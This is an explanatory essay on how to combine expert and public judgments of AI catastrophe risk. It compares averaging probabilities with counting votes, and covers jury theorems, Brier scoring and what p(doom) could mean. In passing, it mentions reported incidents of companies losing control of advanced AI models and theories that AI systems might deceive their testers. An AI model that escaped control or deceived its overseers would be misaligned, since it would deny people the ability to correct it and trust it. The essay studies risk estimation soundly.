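# Averaging probabilities or counting votes: combining many people's judgments of AI catastrophe risk

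## Two ways to combine judgments of AI risk

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out how often they happen, so people who want to know how likely one is usually ask experts. The experts disagree, and there are two basic ways to combine their judgments into a single answer: ask each expert whether AI will cause a catastrophe and count the yeses and noes, or ask how likely a catastrophe is and average the numbers. Academics call counting yes/no opinions "judgment aggregation" and combining probabilities "opinion pooling".

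One survey can yield both a typical probability and a count of votes. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national-security practitioners, most of them current or former government officials, between April and July 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If the survey had instead asked whether this will happen, and people had said yes only if they thought it more likely than not, at least half would have said no. The same beliefs could therefore be reported as a large majority seeing at least a 10% chance of losing control, a median estimate of one in three, or no majority expecting it to happen.

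### Credences, votes and averages

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, start with three imaginary epidemiologists who disagree about whether polio will be gone by 2030. Anya is 20% sure it will be, Bon 60% and Carys 70%. The *mean* of their credences is the sum divided by three, which is 50%. The *median* is the middle credence when the three are put in order, which is Bon's 60%. An extreme opinion can change the mean a lot without changing the median. If Carys's credence rose to 99%, the mean would rise to almost 60%, and the median would still be 60%.

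A *vote* is a yes or a no. If each epidemiologist votes yes when their credence is above 50%, eradication wins by two votes to one, even though the mean of their credences is exactly 50%. The 50% threshold is only a convention, and a pollster can instead let respondents decide what a yes means. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a majority of this looser kind. Someone with a credence of 2% can agree that there is a risk as honestly as someone with a credence of 90%.

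*Odds* express a probability p as p/(1 − p), the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Anya's 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four, and Bon's 60% is odds of 1.5. The change of notation matters much more for small credences, which are common in this field, than for middling ones. Credences of 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, differ by a factor of about ten.

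A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines several people's credences into one, such as by taking their mean or median. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines it more generally as a function that takes each member's probabilities for all the events under consideration, written P₁ to Pₙ for a group of n people, and returns one collective set of probabilities. When the only question is whether a single event will happen, each member needs to give only one number, because the probability that the event won't happen is one minus that number.

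No formula helps if the members have different events in mind. The usual shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential disaster is p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Scribner's list of individual estimates includes 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. The average of those two figures is the probability of a specific event only if both men mean the same thing by doom.

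An *AI catastrophe* is an event of a stated size that AI causes, and an estimate of its probability means little without that size. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population that is over 800 million people, about eighty times the first threshold. One person could consistently give very different credences for the two events.

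### A panel of five

Suppose five experts each estimate the probability that AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period this century. Their estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The median is 5%. One member in five thinks a catastrophe more likely than not. The mean is over three times the median.

Real survey answers can be lopsided in the same way as those of this invented panel. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When most members of a group give low figures and a few give very high ones, the mean is well above the median, and whoever summarizes the answers has to choose which to report.

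### What the combined opinion is for

The choice depends on what the combined opinion is for. Elkin and Pettigrew list several reasons for wanting one: to brief a policymaker, to check how accurate the group's forecasts have been over time, to revise one's own opinion after hearing everyone else's, or to make a decision on behalf of a group such as a company board. They conclude that no single way of pooling works for every occasion. Dietrich and List ask what status the collective opinion should have, and one can draw three aims from their distinctions.

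One aim is to track the truth. The collective opinion should reflect the relevant evidence, and if that requires listening to some members more than others, so be it. Another aim is to represent the members fairly, so that the result is a faithful picture of what they think whether or not they think it for good reasons. The remaining aim is to reach a position on which the group can act. Dietrich and List call this a compromise: the members keep their own opinions and adopt the collective one only when they speak or act for the group. They contrast it with a consensus, in which every member comes to hold the collective opinion personally. Published figures on AI risk are almost always compromises at best. Nobody expects the panel member at 60% to come down to the group's mean because somebody has computed it. (Whether equally competent people who find that they disagree *ought* to move toward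 each other is a separate and unsettled dispute in philosophy. Elkin and Pettigrew describe one camp that would have them split the difference and another that would let them stand firm.)

One rule may not serve all three aims. Truth and fairness, for example, can require different rules when some members are better judges than others. Dietrich and List describe a panel of three climate experts with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that the temperature will rise by more than one degree within twenty years. The plain mean is 0.5. Suppose the expert at 0.3 is known to be much the best of the three. A rule that aims at the truth might then multiply that expert's credence by 0.6 and each of the others by 0.2, which gives 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.42. This may well be a better forecast, but it represents the panel poorly because the other two members each get only a third of the best expert's weight.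 With AI catastrophe, the members would probably disagree about the weights as well, because no one has a track record of predicting such events.

It seems fair to require that a group adopt any probability its members all share, but Dietrich and List warn that this requirement can fail as a guide to the truth. Suppose the five members of a panel each began at 5% and rose to 20% after seeing a piece of evidence that none of the others had seen. The group then has five pieces of evidence pointing the same way, and someone who saw all five might reasonably end up well above 20%. If all five members had instead read the same report, their agreement would give no such reason to go above 20%. The five probabilities are identical in both cases, so the right answer for the group depends on facts about the members' evidence that the probabilities don't show.

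A group that has to act also needs a rule that it can apply one question at a time and that a chairman cannot rig. It can easily have both if the collective probability of each event depends only on the members' credences in that event, because then nobody can shift the panel's figure for AI catastrophe by adding or removing a question about pandemics. Dietrich and List give these as practical arguments for such rules, of which the mean is the best-known example, but they object that the rules may use too little of the information behind the members' opinions. They conclude that the mean can be justified on procedural grounds but not as a way of getting at the truth.

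Fairness can also make a group's judgment harder to act on. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a family of methods that allow a group's opinion to be a range instead of a single number. If one person gives 20% and another 40%, their collective opinion can be the whole interval from 20% to 40%. For the five experts, the same method gives an interval from 0.1% to 60%. This includes every expert's estimate, but a minister who would pay for a precaution at 5% and not at 0.5% couldn't use it to decide whether to pay.

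Majority voting gives each member one vote, a familiar standard of fairness, and it usually produces a decision. The argument that it is accurate relies on jury theorems, which give the conditions under which a group's vote is more likely to be right than one member's. A panel on AI risk may or may not meet those conditions.

### Estimating and deciding

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the probability that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. The story, from the foreword to the national-security survey, illustrates the difference between two questions that discussions of AI risk often conflate: what would make the estimate correct, and how the estimate should affect the decision.

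Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked separately how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk of one would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic advantages a country gains by leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, put the limit below 1%. Another 26% put it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Two people who agree that the risk is 3% can therefore disagree about whether to proceed. Of the 56 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their own limit and 16% placed it in the same range, for a total of 61%. That is about 34 people in a sample of 111, although the foreword describes them as a majority of respondents. The sample also came through professional networks that may favour people already worried about AI. Still, the design is good because it shows how someone can think a catastrophe unlikely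 but still too likely to accept.

Votes can also be about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't infer from this how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might favour a slowdown whether they put the probability at 50% or 1%, depending on how bad the outcome would be and how much would be lost by delaying.

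The *truth target* of a group's answer is the fact or quantity that makes it correct or incorrect. If the answer is a probability, say 5%, it is not obvious what the target is. A century without a catastrophe would be compatible with all five credences on the panel, including the 60%, and would not show which was the right one to have had. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, put the risk at between 10% and 20% in August 2026 and, as Scribner reports, said in the same interview that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

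O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that the results hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They instead asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. This avoids the problem, but a list of worries can't be checked against what later happens either. We also can't tell from the answers how likely researchers think catastrophe is, since someone who names misinformation may still put the chance at 10%.

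If a combined probability had no true value to match, it could still fairly record what a group thinks, and a committee could still agree to act on it, but nobody could call it accurate. The yes/no question is better in this one respect, because once the catastrophe is defined and a date is set, one side of the vote will turn out to be right, depending on whether the catastrophe has happened by that date.

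## What a majority vote on AI risk could be right about

The best-known reason to trust a majority on a question of fact is the first jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann set out its premises in *Jury Theorems*. The group votes on two options, exactly one of which is correct, whatever anyone thinks. Every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct option. The voters are independent, so learning that one of them was right gives no clue to whether another was.

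If these premises hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, among five about 68%, and among 101 about 98%. Voters who are only slightly better than chance need a larger group. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 58% of the time, and among 10,001 about 98%. When voters are worse than chance, larger groups do worse. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

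The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If the coin lands on the truth 60% of the time, 101 tosses will give about 61 correct results on average. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are correct, which is rare because the total is usually within about five of its average. With more tosses, the share of correct results tends to get closer to 60%, and a wrong majority becomes less likely.

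The premise that all voters are equally good matters because, without it, adding voters who beat chance can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time, because the two weaker voters can outvote the expert.

### Four questions, and whether they have answers

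A jury theorem applies only to questions that have a truth target. Here are four statements about AI that one could put to a yes/no vote:

- "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100."
- "The risk is above 10%."
- "AI is a serious danger."
- "Development should slow down."

The statement about 2100 meets this condition once the pollster has defined a catastrophe. People might still argue about whether AI was the cause, for example if a government starts a war on the advice of an AI system, but in most possible futures it will be clear whether the statement was true. That answer will come too late to help anyone who has to decide something in 2026, because only a catastrophe can prove the yes voters right, and the no voters can't be proved right until the century is over.

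The five-expert panel would reject the statement "the risk is above 10%" by three votes to two. Whether the statement has a correct answer depends on what "the risk" means. If it means the respondent's own credence, everyone who answers honestly is right, even people who give opposite answers, so there is no single correct answer for a majority to reach. If it means a probability that holds for everybody, such as the one the available evidence best supports, there may be a single correct answer, but only if such a probability exists.

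In the national-security survey, 61% of definite answers put the risk of catastrophe at or above the respondent's own limit, a count that resembles a vote of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which published the survey, repeated the figure in its announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. The 61% includes both someone with a credence of 2% and a limit of 1% and someone with a credence of 30% and a limit of 20%, although they would vote differently on whether the risk is above 10%. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover this count because the respondents were not choosing between the same two options.

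"AI is a serious danger" is vague. The panel member who puts the risk at 1% might agree with it because even a 1% chance of so many deaths is serious, while the member who puts it at 5% might disagree because they reserve "serious" for things that will probably happen. Adding voters would not settle this, since the two disagree about what the word means as well as about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Some of that gap may come from different beliefs about what AI will do and some from different standards for "very serious", but we can't tell from the percentages how much comes from each.

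Whether development should slow down depends on values as well as facts, since people who agree about the risk may disagree about how much of it to tolerate. Some critics of jury theorems conclude that political choices have no correct answer for voters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends on how the question is worded, using the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union as an example. Asking voters whether they prefer to remain invites a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the UK invites a judgment that could be false. The ballot asked what the UK "should" do, which can be read either way, and moral philosophers dispute whether there is a fact about what a country should do.

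### A correct majority can still hide the danger

The statement about 2100 suits Condorcet's purposes best of the four, but a vote on it can be correct and still mislead. Suppose that 101 experts each have a well-founded credence of 5% in it. They would all vote no, and that verdict would have a 95% chance of being correct. But a 5% chance of an event that kills more than 800 million people means more than 40 million deaths on average. Similarly, passengers voting on whether an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing would crash would vote no and probably be correct, even though the flight would be too dangerous to take.

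The example is realistic, since 5% was also the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it asked about outcomes like human extinction in four differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. At least half of the researchers therefore thought such an outcome much less likely than not, and would have voted no in a yes/no vote.

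A majority vote of the 101 experts is also no more reliable than one expert's vote. They all answer no, so they are either all right or all wrong. Each has a 95% probability of being right, which is far better than chance, but the majority has the same probability. Being right 95% of the time also takes little skill on this sort of question. Anyone who has answered no to every past prediction of the end of the world has a perfect record, and could have achieved it without knowing anything about the dangers in question.

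The philosopher David Estlund raised a related objection to jury theorems. As Dietrich and Spiekermann reconstruct it, if one option is much more specific than the other, voters will tend to reject the specific one even when it is true. For example, you would deny having eaten exactly 139 corn flakes this morning even if you had. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that this matters only when the options are very unequal in specificity, and that voters can still be right more often than wrong overall. That is a fair defence of jury theorems in general, but "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100" specifies one cause, one kind of outcome and one deadline, while "no" covers everything else that might happen. The voters' good overall record would then consist mostly of correct "no" votes, but people worry about the case where the answer is "yes".

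### What shared evidence does to a majority

Experts with different credences don't all vote the same way, but many of them can still be wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't make the votes independent in the theorem's sense. People who have never met may have read the same misleading report, or learned the same methods and concepts. If one of them is wrong, that is some reason to think the evidence was misleading, and so that the others are wrong too.

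Respondents to the AI polls of 2026 were often exposed to the same influences. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. Pollsters working in mid-September were questioning people who had just seen the same news. The national-security survey closed before a series of incidents in which companies lost control of advanced AI models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, told IST that these incidents would surely have influenced the results. If so, many answers would have changed together for the same reason.

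Suppose there is a 75% chance that the evidence everyone shares points towards the truth, in which case each voter is right 70% of the time, and a 25% chance that it is misleading, in which case each voter is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each voter is right 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, but a majority of 101 voters is now right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. A group that large almost always votes for whatever the shared evidence suggests, so it is right about as often as that evidence is, and even a million voters would do no better than 75%.

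If we hold the shared evidence fixed and ask how people vote given that evidence, the theorem's independence premise becomes much more plausible, because votes then differ only through individual factors such as who was paying attention. But this undermines the premise that voters are better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Jurors may be right in most trials, but in this one they will usually be wrong. Independence and better-than-chance voting are each plausible under some way of setting up the problem, but almost never under the same one.

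Their repair replaces the premise that voters beat chance on every problem with a weaker one, which they call *tendency to competence*. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, as long as they do better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they do worse by the same margin. For instance, across the problems a group might face, voters must be 70% reliable at least as often as they are 30% reliable. The example with the shared evidence satisfies this, since the 70% case has a probability of three in four and the 30% case has a probability of one in four.

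With this premise, and if votes are independent once all the shared influences are held fixed, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones. But as a group grows, its reliability rises towards a ceiling instead of certainty. The ceiling is 75% in the example, and it is below 100% whenever some problems would mislead the voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this is the version worth defending, and that the promise of certainty has misled the debate for decades.

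The repaired theorem is a reason to prefer larger groups to smaller ones across many questions, but it gives less assurance about any single question. If the evidence about AI is misleading, a larger survey is more likely to give the wrong answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that people are unlikely to be systematically wrong, because anyone who discovered that they were usually wrong could improve by reversing their answers. This works for weather forecasters, who learn every day how they did, but nobody gets such feedback on their judgments about AI catastrophe.

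The repair also strengthens the case for letting experts talk before they vote. On Condorcet's premises, discussion looks harmful because it makes votes depend on each other. In the repaired theorem, the evidence experts exchange becomes part of what they all share, and it can make each of them a better judge. But copying another person's vote can make the group less reliable. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time when they think for themselves, and each has some chance of copying an opinion leader who is no more reliable than they are. By a formula that Dietrich and Spiekermann quote, if the chance of copying is above one in six, a very large group will be right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time. In a field with figures as prominent as Geoffrey Hinton, it would not be surprising if more than one person in six copied a leader's vote.

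### Polls on whether AI will destroy humanity

Several recent polls have come close to asking people a yes-or-no question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults between 23 and 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. SmarterArticles reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

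The question, as SmarterArticles describes it, asked about a clearly defined event, the destruction of humanity, but set no deadline, so waiting could never prove the pessimists wrong. Respondents also chose phrases such as "somewhat likely" rather than answering yes or no. One person might use that phrase for a 20% chance and another only for chances above 50%, so the 53% figure doesn't necessarily mean that a majority expected humanity to end.

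Another poll produced about half that figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The gap between 53% and 27% is far too large to be sampling error. Some of it may come from polling registered voters instead of all adults, or from the months between the two polls, but the wording of the questions and answers probably explains more. If we treated both polls as votes on whether AI will wipe us out, they would give opposite answers, and we could not use a jury theorem to decide which to believe.

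In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Only "almost certain" clearly implies a probability above one half. The three groups form a majority only when the people who answered "moderate" are included, so the result is closer to a judgment that AI is a serious danger than a prediction that it will cause a catastrophe.

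### Polls on the speed of development

More pollsters have asked about policy. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Three of the polls took place within two weeks of each other in September 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
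|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults, ±2.5 points | What US AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults, ±3.5 points | Whether US AI companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
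| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults, ±2.9 points | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or at about the right pace | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |

CBS and Quinnipiac offered similar choices to the same population about a week apart, but the share who wanted companies to stop or slow down was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac asked specifically about "powerful" systems and gave a reason for the pause, evaluating their safety, which makes it sound temporary and sensible. That is probably why so many more people chose it. The totals also depend on which answers one adds together. It would be just as accurate to report that 87% of Americans in the CBS poll don't want AI companies to stop.

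The jury theorem also has a version for more than two options. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the option with the most votes becomes increasingly likely to be correct as the group grows. "Slow down" got the most votes in both polls, so they agree on this measure. But the theorem still assumes that one of the options is correct, and there is probably no correct speed for people who want different things from AI.

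In the party figures that Hendrix gives, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but only 41% told CBS that they wanted companies to slow down or stop. This may be because AP-NORC asked for a judgment about the present pace, not for a policy. Someone could consistently think AI is developing too fast and still not want a slowdown if, for example, they are more afraid of falling behind China, which is the reason President Trump has given for rejecting one.

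People can also think AI is developing too fast for reasons other than catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many wanted the government to make protecting the country's workforce a priority. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI is developing too fast and still assign zero probability to a catastrophe.

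### Signatures and a survey of researchers

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask for a slowdown. The statement makes one claim about danger, that there is "a real risk" of AI progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Someone who thinks the probability of this is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both sign that.

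A list of signatures is not a vote, because the signers chose themselves and nobody could sign against. Employees who disagreed and employees who never saw the statement are both missing from it. An earlier version of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures, and the later rise doesn't show that opinion had shifted, since the count goes up whenever another supporter hears about the statement. The signatures are good evidence that many people who build these systems, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, are willing to sign the request publicly. One signatory valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate, and public signatures are better for that purpose than a secret ballot.

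In November 2026, Sandle described a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This survey is a weaker case for Condorcet than it may look. Researchers know more about AI than the public does, but that knowledge bears mainly on the factual part of the question. It doesn't make them better judges of how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for safety, and they share much of their evidence with one another. The figure also combines two quite different policies. In the CBS poll, people who wanted to slow down outnumbered those who wanted to stop by more than three to one, and the researchers' majority could be split as unevenly.

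Researchers seemed more optimistic in an older survey. When University College London surveyed more than 4,200 of them in 2024, 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the opposite, according to Tech Brew (2025). Opinion may have changed since then, but the two majorities are compatible, because a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly.

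## What a probability of AI catastrophe could be right about

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth once paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, 787 of them legible, and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected the median to 1,208 pounds and the ox's weight to 1,197, which was also the mean guess. Galton preferred the median because he thought of the competition as a vote, in which a majority would reject any higher figure as too high and any lower one as too low.

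Each guess was the true weight plus an error, so the mean of the guesses was the true weight plus the mean of the errors. Averaging worked because errors in opposite directions cancel. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the mean of 787 guesses would typically be within two or three pounds of the truth, so matching it exactly took a little luck. An error that everyone shares doesn't cancel. If all the guessers had forgotten that the butcher removes the hide, their mean would have been too high however many of them there were. They probably knew about the hide. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that most of them were butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living.

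The mean of the five-expert panel's credences is 17.2%. The experts' errors can cancel only if there is a correct value for them to miss. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain that this would require the event to have a true probability, which each forecaster sees with some independent random error. They find this hard to believe because it amounts to assuming that all the forecasters apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. People usually disagree because they know different things or attend to different parts of what they know. A follow-up paper, *Partial Information Framework* (2015), adds that random error is a more natural explanation when the estimates are repeated readings from a single instrument.

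AI language models may be closer to that case than people are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while AI researchers who answered the same question gave figures from 0% to 100%. But the models have learned from much of the same text, so averaging their answers may only give a precise estimate of what that text leads a model to output, which could be consistently too high or too low.

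A guess of an ox's weight is accurate if it is close to the ox's actual weight. There are four main candidates for what a probability of AI catastrophe should be compared with: the outcome itself, an objective chance, the probability that all the evidence supports, and the frequency of catastrophe in similar cases. Some philosophers and statisticians think there is nothing for such a probability to be right about.

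### The outcome

By the end of the century, the catastrophe the panel is forecasting either will or won't have happened. We can write the outcome as 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and call a forecast good if it is close to that number. Satopää and colleagues choose the outcome as the target because we can observe it and it avoids the controversial idea of a "true" probability.

By this standard all five experts are wrong, and they can differ only in how wrong they are. The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

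| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 5% (also the median) | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 17.2% (the mean) | 0.030 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If no catastrophe happens, the expert at 0.1% does best, though someone who had said zero would have done even better. If one happens, the expert at 60% does best. The median is more accurate than the mean if there is no catastrophe and less accurate if there is one.

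We can instead ask which forecast has the better *expected* score. If the chance of catastrophe is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the forecast closer to p has the better expected score. The halfway point between the panel's median of 5% and its mean of 17.2% is 11.1%, so the median is the better forecast if the chance is below 11.1%, and the mean is better if it is above. To choose between them this way, we would need to know which side of 11.1% the chance is on, but the chance is what we wanted to learn from the panel.

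By the same formula, a forecaster whose credence is p gets the best expected Brier score by reporting p, and so has no reason to exaggerate. This makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

A single outcome can't show which forecast was better. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the mean is the better forecast, but there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens and the median scores better. Scoring thousands of forecasts would help, but there is only one century to score, and nobody could score it if humans went extinct.

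*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes one attempt to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it judges forecasts against other forecasters' opinions instead of the outcome. The 241 language models could probably predict one another very well, but this wouldn't show that 10% was a good estimate.

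The main objection to using the outcome as the target is that we want to be able to call a probability wrong even when it matches the outcome. A person who plays one round of Russian roulette and survives was still wrong to think the risk was zero. There seems to have been a fact about the risk, separate from what happened.

### An objective chance

If a revolver has one bullet in its six chambers and the cylinder is spun fairly, the chance of it firing is one in six, whatever the player believes. If an AI catastrophe has a chance like this, the experts could be trying to estimate it. Some economists write as though it does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) refers to "the true p(doom)", without predicting its value.

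*Making Sense of P(doom)* (2025), a blog post, gives a literal account of what the chance could be. On one reading of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is the share of branches in which one happens. If this is right, the chance is a real quantity, like the weight of an ox. But by the post's own account nobody can measure it, so in practice we are left with our best-informed guesses.

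Many statisticians doubt that such a quantity usually exists. In a passage quoted in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), David Spiegelhalter argues that people construct numerical probabilities, even those in weather forecasts, out of judgments and assumptions, and that in most circumstances these numbers aren't even estimates of a true underlying quantity. The revolver is a special case because we understand the mechanism and can spin the cylinder again. If physics has already fixed the course of the century, the chance of catastrophe is already 0 or 1, and this target is the same as the outcome.

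If the course of the century isn't fixed, the chance of catastrophe depends on what people do. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that for asteroids, we can handle this by asking how likely an impact would be if nobody tried to prevent it. AI has no similar baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Two experts could give different probabilities because they imagine different amounts of precaution, and each could be right about the case they had in mind.

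### What the evidence supports

A probability can also be right or wrong given the evidence. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each should now give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin, because that coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time. The best answer for the pair is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw separate flips. So there can be a correct probability before anyone checks which coin it is, and it can be one that neither forecaster gave.

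This is an attractive target for a panel on AI risk. It explains how someone can be wrong about the risk before anything has happened, for example by overlooking important evidence, and it gives the experts a reason to listen to one another. In the coin example, though, everyone agrees that the two coins were equally likely to be picked, and everyone agrees on how often each lands heads. Experts on AI risk disagree about how likely each hypothesis was before seeing the evidence, and about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

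*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (2026) turns this into an argument that the evidence can't determine a single probability. By Bayes' theorem, a person's odds after seeing some evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. People with very different opinions about whether an asteroid will hit Earth will end up agreeing, because observations of its orbit are much more probable under some answers than others. But another year of AI progress without a catastrophe is about what both optimists and pessimists expected, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and both should keep roughly the credences they had.

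Experts can still disagree widely after seeing strong evidence. Suppose the whole panel sees something that is ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. The expert at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and the expert at 60% to about 94%. Experts with different theories could even revise their credences in opposite directions, and the post gives the example of a new AI system that finds many unknown security flaws.

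One commenter objected that strong evidence is common. Arguments about AI doom rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and the commenter thought a sufficiently patient reasoner could settle these using what is already known. The commenter also argued that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could work out that they were in trouble if they saw a meteor the size of the Moon approaching. The post's author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would understand how it moves. But the author answered that the mechanism is in dispute with AI, and that more thinking can't supply evidence to distinguish between the rival theories.

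The author seems right that one year without a catastrophe tells us little, but assumes that the likelihood ratio is near 1 for *all* the available evidence. Theories on which AI is likely to kill us usually imply something about how AI systems will behave before then, such as whether they will deceive the people testing them, and we can check that. The author relies on such checks too, in proposing that rival camps agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on what seeing it would mean. The post concludes that the evidence leaves a range of probabilities, not that every number is as good as any other. If so, the expert who says 0.1% could still be wrong, because that number could be outside the range, even though no single number inside it is correct.

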